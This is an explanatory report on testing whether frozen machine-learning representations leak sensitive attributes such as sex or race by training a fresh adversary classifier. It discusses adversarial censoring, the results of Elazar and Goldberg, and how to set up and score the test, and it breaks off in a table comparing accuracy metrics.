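# Measuring information leakage by training a fresh adversary on a frozen representation

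## What is being tested, and why would anyone test it?

Machine-learning models rarely work directly on a person's raw record. A first model, the encoder, turns the record (a form, a scan, a page of text) into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called a representation or embedding. Other models then work from this vector. One encoder can serve many later tasks, so an organisation can compute the representations once and share them in place of the original data. But the representations may still reveal sensitive attributes that nobody meant to share, such as a person's sex, race or age. To test for this, researchers keep the encoder fixed, train a new classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors, and measure how often it predicts correctly.

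Suppose a bank holds records of loan applicants' income, occupation, postcode, repayment history and sex. It wants outside firms to build models from this data, one to predict defaults and another to price insurance, but it doesn't want to hand over the records. So it uses an encoder to turn each record into fifty numbers and sends the firms those instead. Each firm trains its own model, called a downstream classifier, on the numbers. The bank would like to tell its customers that the numbers no longer reveal their sex. Nobody can check this by looking at the numbers, because they are unlabelled and none of them has to correspond to anything a person could name.

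Hospitals already face this situation. Sharing vectors instead of medical images saves storage, transmission and computing, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an increasingly attractive format for research across several centres. But the vectors can still reveal information about patients. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) ran brain scans from two datasets through five pretrained encoders, none of which had been trained to predict sex. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, to predict each patient's recorded sex from the vectors. Its predictions reached 90.9% on one dataset and 95.5% on the other, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

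### Why deleting the column is not enough

The obvious remedy, deleting the sex column from the bank's records before encoding them, is not enough, because other columns, such as occupation and career breaks, can still be used to predict sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this remedy "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because of such redundant encodings. The standard example is postcodes in the United States. They correlate with ethnicity, as Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, so they reveal a good deal about it even in a dataset with no ethnicity column.

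How much the remaining features reveal varies by dataset. In *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), a classifier found only a weak signal, predicting customers' sex from other features with 59.64% accuracy when always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55.6%. The signal in the brain scans was very strong, even though they never had a sex column to delete.

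An ordinary encoder does nothing to remove such signals, since it is meant to keep whatever might be useful. Researchers have therefore built encoders designed to keep as much of the record as possible while removing the sensitive attribute. Training or editing a representation for this purpose is called censoring. Researchers have mostly tested censored representations, though the test works on any encoder.

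### Who makes the vectors and who uses them

The idea of censoring grew out of a division of labour between parties who do not trust each other. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) starts from a newspaper report about an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments. A credit card company used the segments to decide which card to show each visitor, raising fears that it would steer minorities towards worse offers. In the paper's scheme, the network is a trusted data owner and the card company is a vendor, free to pursue its own profit. The fairness guarantee must hold without knowing anything about the vendor or trusting it.

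*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) described the arrangement in the form still used. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, learns an encoder that hides group membership. Vendors receive only the representations and build whatever classifiers they like from them. Later papers call the parties owner and vendor, producer and consumer, or custodian and recipient. This report uses "producer" and "user". In the running example, the bank is the producer and the outside firms are the users.

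This arrangement is attractive because only the producer has to handle the sensitive attribute or think about fairness, and one set of vectors can serve unrelated users. Zemel and colleagues tested it on census data. They trained an encoder to hide sex while keeping what predicts income, then used its vectors to predict age, a task it had not been trained for. Compared with a predictor using the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the difference between the sexes in positive predictions fell by more than 97%. This was a single experiment with a linear predictor. Cerrato and colleagues call this separation of concerns between producer and user the only advantage unique to fair representations; a party that both holds the data and makes the decisions has other methods that are easier to interpret.

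The arrangement also creates the need for a test. The producer never sees the users' models, many of which do not exist yet, so it has to check the vectors themselves before releasing them.

### What the producer wants to promise

The producer wants to promise that someone who holds the vectors cannot infer the sensitive attribute. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) describe giving information to a third party while being sure that it cannot work out certain sensitive variables. The promise can matter in law. According to Bajar and colleagues, guidelines that the European Data Protection Board issued in 2026 name "no inference" as one of three criteria for treating data as anonymous. The other two concern isolating a person's record and linking records to each other.

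This privacy claim needs a limit when the sensitive attribute is correlated with what users are allowed to predict. He and colleagues study chest X-ray vectors that a hospital releases for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which points to past invasive treatment. Tubes and diagnosis are so strongly associated that anyone who learns the diagnosis can make a fair guess about the tube without seeing a vector. He and colleagues call that guess imputation, and no censoring will stop it as long as the vectors remain useful for the diagnosis. The hospital can sensibly promise only that the vectors add nothing about the tube beyond what can be inferred from the diagnosis. He and colleagues call anything the vectors do add "conditional leakage".

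The other promise is fairness, meaning that no downstream classifier can treat the groups differently, even if its maker wants it to. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, consider this the key promise of the field, and they explicitly include users who "actively aim to discriminate". Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, distinguish that hostile user from an indifferent one, who wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair. A producer who has protected the vectors against the hostile user need not worry about the indifferent one, because the hostile user can discriminate at least as much as the indifferent one will.

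One test bears on both privacy and fairness because a lender who approves more men than women has, in effect, built a predictor of sex. If you read every "approved" as "man" and every "rejected" as "woman", your guesses will beat chance. So if nothing can predict sex from the vectors, no lending rule that works from the vectors can favour either sex. Madras and colleagues prove an exact version of this. The promises of privacy and fairness cover only what people compute from the vectors. They don't cover a firm that joins the bank's fifty numbers to a customer list with first names, which is why Zemel and colleagues restrict the vendor to the representations.

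### What counts as treating groups differently

The fairness claim means nothing until someone says what equal treatment is, and two definitions dominate this literature. Demographic parity requires that the positive decision reach both groups at the same rate:

P(approved | man) = P(approved | woman).

The difference between the two rates is the demographic parity gap. Older papers call the same requirement statistical parity, and the gap "discrimination".

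Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares like with like. Among people who would in fact repay, men and women must have the same chance of approval, and the same must hold among people who would default. In symbols, for both values of the true outcome *y*,

P(approved | man, *y*) = P(approved | woman, *y*).

A weaker version, equal opportunity, asks for this only among those who would repay.

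Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the bank, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women would repay. Three imaginary lenders show how much the definitions can differ.

| Lender | Men approved | Women approved | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees every default | 300 who repay | 200 who repay | 20 points | Holds |
| Approves 90% of those who would repay and 15% of those who would not | 270 who repay, 30 who default | 180 who repay, 45 who default | 15 points | Holds |
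| Chooses men with care and women badly | 200 who repay | 200 who default | 0 points | Fails |

The first and last rows show Hardt and colleagues' two objections to demographic parity. Demographic parity forbids a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in how often they repay, and it lets a lender pick good risks from one group and bad risks from the other as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Dwork and colleagues raised the second objection earlier. Most work on fair representations still uses demographic parity, and the plain version of the test, in which the classifier sees only the vector, checks only demographic parity. To check equalised odds, the tester has to give the classifier the true outcome along with the vector, as Madras and colleagues do.

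### The test, and how to read its score

The tester first freezes the encoder, so that no further training changes it, and computes vectors for people whose sensitive attribute is on record. The tester then trains a new classifier, the fresh adversary, to predict the attribute from some of these vectors, and measures how often it is right about people who were not in its training data. The leakage is the amount by which this accuracy exceeds that of guessing. If there is no leakage, the tester has some evidence for the promises above.

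When one group is much larger than the other, a classifier can be right most of the time by always guessing the larger group. In the transactions study, a classifier working from raw features rather than an encoder's vectors identified customers' age group correctly 72.13% of the time. Always naming the larger group would have scored 72.09%, because it contained 143,612 of the 199,223 people tested. The classifier had learned to name the larger group almost every time, so it recognised 99.7% of that group and only 0.9% of the smaller one.

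Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal group sizes by averaging the accuracy within each group. For the age classifier, that gives (99.7% + 0.9%) / 2 = 50.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two groups of any size. Perfect prediction scores 100%. The guessing level falls as the number of groups grows, to 20% for five groups.

### Where the test came from

Judging a representation by how well a predictor can recover the sensitive attribute from it goes back to Zemel and colleagues. Their encoder compares each person with a set of learned prototypes and outputs the probability of assigning the person to each one. During training, a penalty pushes the two groups towards the same average probability for every prototype. After training, the researchers built a new predictor of the attribute, a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities. They compared its accuracy with the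 50% expected from guessing and with the accuracy of a linear predictor given the raw data minus the attribute's column. On all three of their datasets, covering credit, income and hospital stays, accuracy fell substantially towards 50%. They added a caveat, which still applies, that this result "is specific to the method of predicting S", where S is the attribute.

They also reported that, in the income data, the two groups' average probabilities differed by at most 0.0027 on any prototype, and concluded that the representation had essentially forgotten the attribute. That conclusion holds for a user who learns only one prototype per person, drawn at random according to the probabilities. But in their transfer experiment the user received all the probabilities, which can reveal the attribute even when the averages are equal. Suppose half the men have probability 0 for some prototype and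 the other half have probability 1, while every woman has 0.5. The averages are equal, and a weighted sum of such numbers cannot separate the groups, but checking whether the probability is 0.5 identifies every woman.

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) pointed out this weakness in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* and reported what looks like an example of it. They trained two classifiers to predict the attribute from the representation, a linear one (logistic regression) and a nonlinear one (a random forest). On the income data, their own implementation of Zemel and colleagues' method had the smallest demographic parity gap of all the methods they compared, but the random forest could still predict the attribute from its vectors. A producer who had checked only whether one classifier's decisions looked fair would therefore have overstated how well the representation hid the attribute.

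The practice spread from there. *iFair* (2018) calls attribute prediction a "reasonable proxy" for how much protected information a representation retains, and reports the score of a logistic regression as "adversarial accuracy". *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, warns that users with more powerful models than the producer's may recover the protected attribute, and considers this as much a problem for auditors and regulators as for producers.

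Edwards and Storkey instead made attribute prediction part of training. A neural network, the training adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the representation, while the encoder is trained to make it fail. For the fairness experiments, they reported the accuracy and demographic parity gap of a predictor trained along with the encoder, but did not train a new adversary on the finished representations. A new adversary is needed even when the training adversary fails because, as Jovanović and colleagues note, experiments from 2018 onwards showed that training against an adversary often makes representations look much fairer than they are.

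## Why train a new adversary after the encoder is finished?

Training a second adversary can be useful even when the first predicts the attribute no better than chance. The first may have failed only because the encoder kept changing during training, while the vectors still encoded the attribute.

### How adversarial censoring works

Adversarial censoring trains three models together. The encoder *h* turns a record *x* into a vector *h(x)*. A task classifier *c* uses the vector to predict the outcome *y* for which the vector should stay useful, such as repayment. The training adversary *a* uses the same vector to predict the sensitive attribute *s*. Each prediction has a loss *L*, a number that is small when the model gave the right answer a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. Training adjusts the adversary to minimise

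L(a(h(x)), s),

and adjusts the encoder and the task classifier to minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), s).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the adversary does worse. The weight λ sets how much this matters relative to task accuracy.

Many implementations use a gradient reversal layer, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). They wanted a model trained on one collection of data to work on another, so their adversary predicted which collection an input came from. Normally, a neural network's forward pass computes predictions and their loss, and its backward pass computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Training then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

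The gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the vector through unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. Training therefore adjusts the adversary's weights to reduce the adversary's loss, while the encoder's weights, which receive the reversed gradient, change to increase it. When λ is zero, the adversary has no effect on the encoder.

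*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes training the encoder and adversary together as converging to a saddle point, where neither can improve by changing alone. If training reached that point and the adversary did no better than chance, no other adversary of the same kind could do better against the finished encoder. In practice, the two take small steps in turn, and a score of 50% on the training curve doesn't show that they have reached a saddle point.

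### How the adversary can fail while the attribute remains

Suppose one of the fifty numbers in the bank's vectors is +1 for every man and −1 for every woman. The training adversary learns that positive means man and scores 100%. The encoder then flips the sign, so that men get −1 and women +1. The adversary, still using its old rule, is wrong about everyone. The encoder's objective rewards the adversary's very high loss, but the vectors reveal sex as completely as before. A fresh adversary learns that negative means man and scores 100%.

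A score of 0% might make the producer suspicious, since reversing every guess would give a perfect predictor. But the encoder can also produce a reassuring 50% by setting the first number to zero for everybody and storing sex in a second number, to which the adversary happens to give no weight. The adversary then gives everyone the same answer and is right about half the time, while a fresh adversary again scores 100%.

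One would hope that the old adversary soon catches up and that, after enough rounds, the encoder gives up storing the attribute. The simplest version of the game can be worked out exactly, and it does not end that way. Let the encoder store sex as +*a* for men and −*a* for women, let the adversary multiply that number by a weight *w* to get its prediction, and leave out the task. With the usual logistic loss, the adversary's loss is log(1 + e^(−wa)) for every person. If both sides take a step of size η at the same moment, then

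- *w* becomes *w* + η*ga*,
- *a* becomes *a* − η*gw*,

where *g* = 1/(1 + e^(wa)). Squaring and adding the new values gives

new (w² + a²) = (1 + η²g²) × old (w² + a²).

The saddle point is at *w* = *a* = 0, where the encoder stores nothing, but every training step moves *w* and *a* further from it in a widening spiral. The stored number keeps changing sign, the adversary's accuracy swings between 100% and 0%, and a fresh adversary would score 100% if training stopped at almost any point. Real networks have far more weights and a task to perform, so they may not behave this way, but the procedure does not prevent it.

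One problem is that the objective rewards the encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong. *SISER* (2026), a method for recognising emotion in speech without revealing the speaker, criticises gradient reversal because an encoder can satisfy the objective by making everyone look like one particular other speaker. Training the encoder so that the adversary gives every answer the same probability instead removes the reward for flipping the sign. It doesn't help when the attribute is in a number the adversary doesn't use, because the adversary's probabilities are then already even.

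### The experiment on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked whether this happens in practice. They used tweets and two harmless tasks. In the sentiment task, the model predicted whether a tweet's emojis had been happy or sad. In the mention task, it predicted whether the tweet had addressed another user. The researchers had removed the emojis and mentions from the text. The sensitive attributes, each split into two groups, were race, gender and age (18 to 34 against 35 and over).

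The encoder was a one-layer LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a vector of 300 numbers after each word. Both adversaries were small neural networks with the same architecture, a single hidden layer of 300 units. In each dataset, they trained on the same set of about 160,000 tweets and were tested on the same 10,000. The researchers balanced the data so that each group and each task label made up half of it, which means random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With this balance, an adversary also could not score above 50% just by working out the sentiment and guessing race from that.

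During training, the adversary's accuracy dropped and then hovered around 50%. When the encoder was trained to predict sentiment and the adversary to predict race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a fresh adversary, which scored 56.0%. On 10,000 test tweets, random guessing would score within about one point of 50% in 95% of trials, so the six-point difference is not noise. In all four settings, the fresh adversary scored higher than the one used in training.

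| Task | Attribute | Fresh adversary, uncensored encoder | Fresh adversary, censored encoder | Task accuracy before and after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Censoring reduced the leakage in every row, but by very different amounts. It removed about 59% of the excess over guessing in the first row and only 16% in the third. The training adversary scored close to 50% in both cases, so a producer watching only that score would have concluded that the two encoders leaked equally little.

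Predicting race was hard for the fresh adversary in the table because it was trained on the same tweets used to train the encoder to hide race. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy for race under the sentiment task rose to 59.7%. Later researchers have disputed how far the 2018 leak generalises.

These numbers are limited as evidence about race itself, because a statistical model inferred each author's race from location and the words in the tweets. The two groups are really writers of African-American English and writers of Standard American English. Elazar and Goldberg call this an extreme case, in which the language is bound to predict the attribute. The gender and age labels are more reliable because people assigned them by looking up 436 users' profiles. Those attributes leaked too.

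The researchers also audited DeepMoji, an encoder that other people were already using. It had learned from 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis fits a sentence, and its makers offered it as a general encoder for mood and sarcasm. It had not been trained to hide demographic attributes. Fresh adversaries predicted race from its vectors with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%. An LSTM that the researchers trained solely to predict these attributes did about as well, with accuracies of 83.9%, 67.7% and 64.8%.

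### Making the training adversary stronger

If the training adversary misses something, the natural response is to improve it. Elazar and Goldberg widened its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, while keeping the fresh adversary at 300. They varied λ between 0.5 and 5. They also trained the encoder against two, three or five adversaries at once, each starting from different random weights, hoping each would detect a different trace of the attribute.

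Each of these changes reduced leakage in some cases, but none eliminated it. With five adversaries, leakage fell from 56.0% to 54.8% for race under the sentiment task and from 58.5% to 54.1% for gender. The lowest leakage for age was 53.2%, with λ at 5, but accuracy on the mention task fell by 3.5 points. An adversary of 8,000 units reduced leakage to 55.4% for gender but left it at 59.8% for age, slightly higher than with no censoring. For race, no wider adversary did better than the original, and raising λ to 3 increased leakage to 60.2%. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier never did better than guessing, and with ten adversaries the main task failed to train.

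They repeated the sentiment experiment on data in which race and sentiment were correlated, as attributes and outcomes often are in practice. The fresh adversary still trained on balanced data. Training the encoder against the standard adversary reduced the leakage from 73.5% to 60.6%, but widening that adversary to 5,000 units brought it back up to 69.4%. So strengthening the training adversary does not reliably reduce leakage, and a producer needs a fresh adversary to find out whether the change helped.

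### Why the training adversary misses the attribute

Several explanations are on offer, and the experiments allow some sorting among them.

Elazar and Goldberg tested and rejected overfitting as an explanation for the leakage. The encoder and the adversary might have removed the attribute completely from the training tweets and failed only on new ones. To check this, they trained fresh adversaries on 90% of the original training tweets and scored them on the other 10%. If overfitting were the cause, the scores would have been about 50%. They were between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute could still be recovered from tweets the encoder had trained on.

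Rare words may account for some of the leak. A word that only one group uses, and uses seldom, gives the encoder few chances to learn to disguise it. The researchers trained ten fresh adversaries and collected the tweets whose race at least nine of them got right. The words in these tweets were significantly rarer than the words in tweets on which the ten split evenly. But another of their experiments suggests that this is the smaller part. An LSTM encoder has a table of word vectors and a recurrent part that combines them, and the researchers swapped these between a leaky encoder and a well-censored one. With the leaky word table and the censored recurrent part, a fresh adversary scored 59.3%. With the leaky recurrent part and the censored word table, it scored 67.8%. Most of the leak came from how the encoder combined words. (The parts came from separately trained models, so the exact figures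 deserve some caution.)

A third explanation is that the adversary lags behind the encoder, as in the sign-flip example. In *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, Klein and Nabi (2025) attribute poor censoring to the models learning at different speeds. If this were the only cause, giving the adversary more time should fix the censoring. Elazar and Goldberg tried training the adversary for a while before its gradient reached the encoder, and also tried restarting it from scratch at intervals. Neither did better than the methods above.

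In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to remove the lag. They trained a network to estimate the age of mice from gene activity while hiding each sample's sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. In every training step they updated the adversary five times and then the encoder twice, explicitly to make the adversary a strong attacker. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, which looked like success, but a logistic regression they then trained on the frozen vectors still recovered considerable signal about the hidden attributes. Stronger censoring mostly reduced this signal, though not steadily.

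The fresh adversary was a logistic regression, which only takes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. The training adversary was a network several layers deep, which should be able to represent such a sum or come close to it, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain its failure. More likely, joint training never brought it to the right weights for the final encoder.

Paul and colleagues instead stress that when an attribute is correlated with the target, an encoder cannot discard the attribute completely and still predict the target well. That may well apply to their mice, but it can't explain the tweets, where balancing had removed any correlation between attribute and task. The difficulty of solving the min-max problem remains a possible explanation in both cases. Alternating gradient steps are a rough way to look for a saddle point, and there is no general guarantee that they find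 one.

### The same gap in other recent work

The same gap appears in newer networks and in data other than tweets. In *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction*, Hafsati and Loughzali (2026) trained a model to predict when a listener in a meeting will say something like "mm-hm", and used gradient reversal to hide which of 146 listeners it was. They found that the training adversary can fall to chance accuracy while the listener's identity stays recoverable. Even with λ at 1, a fresh adversary of the same architecture identified the right listener 55.1% of the time, compared with 69.9% without censoring and 0.69% by guessing. Censoring removed only about a fifth of the leakage, and stronger censoring made the model worse at its task.

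In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) show that a good result can also disappear with further training. They applied gradient reversal to a language model that summarises hospital notes, targeting the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Fresh adversaries then tried to predict the patient's recorded race from that state. The five groups were of equal size, so guessing would score 20%. After 1,200 training steps, a linear adversary scored 20.3% and a small neural network 20.6%, neither distinguishable from guessing. After 2,000 steps of the same run, they scored 22.7% and 22.8%. An encoder trained for as long without adversarial pressure gave 23.0% and 21.9%, so the benefit had more or less gone by then.

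The leak in that vector was small to begin with. A linear adversary still scored about 32% on a different vector from the same model, the average of its internal states over the whole prompt, at the step where the first vector appeared to leak nothing. The fresh adversary therefore has to work on the exact vectors that the producer will release, computed by the same version of the encoder. For this reason, Liu and colleagues save the encoder at intervals during training and use fresh adversaries on held-out data to choose among the saved versions.

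### How new censoring methods are checked

Elazar and Goldberg complained that a contemporary paper on private text representations had reported only its training adversary's accuracy. Several recent methods report more than that. Klein and Nabi assume that no one can guarantee privacy against every unseen attacker (fair normalizing flows, encoders designed so that a limit on any adversary's accuracy can be calculated, are a partial exception). They therefore train a new classifier after censoring, and then a second one with about twice the capacity. On photographs of celebrities, the first identified the person 0.7% of the time and the second 0.9%, compared with 75.1% before they added the adversarial part of the training. Both classifiers still did many times better than guessing evenly among the dataset's 10,177 people, which would succeed about 0.01% of the time.

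Sometimes the fresh adversary's result largely confirms that the censoring worked. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses gradient reversal in a model for spreadsheet-like data, then trains XGBoost, a strong classifier built from many decision trees, on the finished vectors. The score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Censoring with λ at 25 lowered the AUC from 0.746 to 0.542.

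Researchers also train fresh adversaries to test methods that don't use an adversary during training. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) divide the numbers in a vector into a "Fair Space", which the task classifier may use, and a "Sensitive Space", which it may not. They froze the trained model and fitted a linear adversary and a small neural network to the Fair Space. The neural network could still recover the sensitive attribute in every setting. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds random noise to the part of an image model that carries the sensitive attribute, reports that attackers with more hidden layers recover more of it.

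Not every study trains a new adversary after censoring. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used gradient reversal to hide gender in a model that scores synthetic job applications. Before censoring, a classifier using the vectors and the structured CV data predicted gender with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy, depending on the embedding model, even with names, pronouns and titles removed from the applicants' biographies. After censoring, they compared only the scores that men and women received. Those scores became more equal on the original biographies, but Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained no new classifier on the censored vectors, so their results don't show how much gender information another user could still recover from the vectors.

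## How is the test carried out?

Training a classifier on frozen vectors is routine, but choices about data and scoring can change the result more than censoring does. A bank that wanted a trustworthy answer before releasing its fifty numbers per applicant would take the following steps.

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the vectors exactly as users will receive them. If the bank releases fifty numbers, the adversary gets those fifty and nothing from the encoder's earlier layers. When the encoder and a task classifier form a single network, the tester has to pick a layer. Cerrato and colleagues take the second-to-last one, whose output feeds the network's own decision.
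2. Divide the people into a training set, a validation set and a test set, with all of one person's records in the same set. Ideally the encoder has never seen any of these people, because the bank will go on encoding new applicants.
3. Decide whether the adversary may profit from the outcome that users are meant to predict, such as repayment. If it may not, balance the groups within each outcome.
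4. Train adversaries of several kinds, for example a logistic regression, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network. A pattern that one kind cannot express may be obvious to another.
5. Tune each adversary on the validation set, trying different sizes, learning rates and lengths of training, because a badly tuned adversary makes any encoder look safe. Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, gave their attackers more and more training on vectors computed from credit records. After 80 passes through the data, the attackers predicted applicants' age group with a balanced accuracy of about 62% for the older methods and 57.9% for the new one.
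6. Choose the adversary with the best validation score, and only then score it on the test set. Someone who tries twenty adversaries on the test set and reports the best will find leakage where there is none. Twenty adversaries that guess at random, independently of each other, produce a best score of about 50.9% on 10,000 people.
7. Repeat the procedure with different random seeds and splits, since a neural network starts from random weights and can end in a good or a bad solution. Wasif and colleagues averaged over 30 seeds, and Cerrato and colleagues used 15 random splits.
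8. Report the test scores with their uncertainty, the baselines, the number of people in each group, the kinds of adversary and the settings tried. Cerrato and colleagues found that earlier papers trained varying numbers of classifiers and did not always give their settings, which makes their results hard to compare. They replaced the hand-picked classifiers with an automated model search.

### Keeping people apart

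Step 2 matters whenever people supply more than one record. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* explains why with an imaginary test that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor predictor of the disease here, and a classifier tested on a person who was not in its training data is right roughly half the time. If each person contributes ten measurements and the researchers split these at random, the training data already include measurements from the person who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second, labelled as healthy. The classifier then scores 100% because it has learned to recognise the four people by their speeds.

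Like a diagnosis, a sensitive attribute is usually the same in all of a person's records, so an adversary can predict it by recognising people it saw in training. This effect is large in real data. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, a logistic regression predicted depression from recordings of brain activity with an AUC of 0.9996 when the researchers split the recordings at random, and 0.939 when they split them by person. They also trained a classifier to recognise the people without showing it any diagnoses. When they replaced each recognised person with that person's diagnosis, the AUC was 1.000.

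Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, tested four encoders for recognising everyday sounds and found that a logistic regression could predict a speaker's gender from the encoders' vectors with 73% to 100% balanced accuracy. The data were 100 two-second clips from five speakers, split by clip, so the same speakers appeared in both the training and test sets. With about 15 training clips per speaker, an adversary can reach 100% by recognising each voice and remembering that speaker's gender. Chhaglani points out that the results therefore concern these five speakers and may not carry over to new ones.

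Splitting by person suits this test because the bank is worried about a firm that wants to know the sex of applicants for whom it has no label, and those applicants are also new to the firm's classifier. However, this split can understate the leak. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* argues that it is not always a valid substitute for a random split. When people differ a great deal, the training set may not resemble the test set, and the classifier then does worse than it would with more varied training data. If the training set is too narrow, recruiting more people is a better remedy than switching to a random split.

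### Balancing the outcome

Suppose that men make up 80% of the bank's applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. An adversary that can predict repayment from the vectors doesn't need any other information about sex. It guesses "man" for everyone it expects to repay and "woman" for everyone else. If it is right about repayment with probability *q* in both groups, its accuracy for sex is

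0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*,

which comes to 74% when *q* is 90%, and 80% when *q* is 100%. Any vectors that are useful for predicting repayment will allow this, however well the encoder has hidden everything else about sex.

Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder on tweets with an 80/20 correlation between the protected attribute and the task label, but they ran the adversary on balanced tweets, where it could not infer race from sentiment. Before censoring, the adversary predicted race with 73.5% accuracy from this encoder, compared with 64.5% from an encoder trained on balanced data. The first encoder must therefore have stored more about race because race helped it predict sentiment. In the mention task, the same comparison gave 64.0% against 60.1% for gender, and almost no difference for age.

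The simplest way to balance the data is to discard some of it. With 10,000 applicants, half of whom would repay, the 80/20 link leaves only 1,000 women among the repayers and 1,000 men among the defaulters, so the tester can keep only 4,000 people. Weighting the applicants preserves more information. If each person in a large cell counts 0.625 times and each person in a small cell 2.5 times, the four combinations of sex and outcome have equal total weight, and the sample is as informative as about 6,400 equally weighted people. If nothing else distinguishes the groups, every classifier then has an expected weighted accuracy of 50%. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) develops the weighting idea for matching two groups on any set of known characteristics.

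Whether to balance the data depends on what the bank has promised. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates for men and women, even if they repay at different rates. Leakage through repayment breaks that promise, so a bank that promises parity should run the adversary on the natural mix of applicants. A bank that promises only that the vectors contain no information about sex beyond what repayment provides should use a balanced mix. The two scores measure different things, so it makes sense to report both.

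### What to compare the score with

The simplest baseline for the adversary's accuracy is the score from always guessing the larger group. A second baseline is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the raw input, which gives an idea of how much information there was to leak. For race, the adversary scored 64.5% on the sentiment encoder's vectors, well below the 83.9% reached from the text. An adversary can also beat the raw-input score, and one trained on DeepMoji's vectors did slightly better than the classifier trained on the text. This is possible because a well-trained encoder can make the information in its input much easier to learn from, although it cannot add any.

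A third comparison uses an untrained encoder with the same architecture and random weights. Random weights scramble the input but may preserve much of its information, so an adversary may still do well. If an adversary scores no higher on the trained encoder, training did not make the attribute easier to find. This helps explain the leak, but the leak still matters because a user can exploit either encoder equally well.

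For a privacy promise, the most important comparison is with what an attacker could guess without the vectors. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) examined attackers who know most of a person's record and use a model trained on that record to infer a missing sensitive attribute. They compared these attacks with imputation, in which an attacker without access to the model trains a neural network to predict the missing attribute from the known ones. For race in US census records, always guessing the most common answer was right 78% of the time, imputation 82%, and the best attack that queried the model 83%. In three of their four comparisons, guessing the most common answer did at least as well as three of the four attacks.

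Anyone who saw only the 83% would have blamed the model for a score that was almost entirely achievable without it. To avoid this, the bank can train one adversary on facts a firm might already hold, such as occupation and postcode, and another on the same facts plus the fifty numbers. The difference between their scores measures how much the release adds to what the firm could already predict.

That difference depends on how much data the attacker already has. In another experiment on hospital records, Jayaraman and Evans had each attacker pick the 100 patients it judged most likely to be Hispanic, from a population that was about 28% Hispanic. One attacker could read the outputs of the neurons inside a trained model, which is close to having a representation.

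| Records the attacker holds | Correct among 100, imputation alone | Correct among 100, using neuron outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 50 |

The model doubled the attacker's success with 50 records but added almost nothing to it with 5,000. A tester who gives the baseline plenty of data assumes a well-informed attacker and may miss what the vectors would reveal to a less informed one.

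### Which score to report

When groups differ in size, high accuracy may not indicate a leak, as with the age-group classifier above, but a real leak can also leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and one number in their vectors is a flag that is set for 180 people in A and 80 in B. A flagged person has a 31% chance of being in B, compared with 3% for everyone else, so the vectors leak information about group membership. But A is still the more likely group for every person, so an adversary that always picks the more likely group makes the same guesses as one that ignores the vectors.

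| Adversary | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the vector and gives everyone a 10% chance of being in B | 90% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.469 bits |
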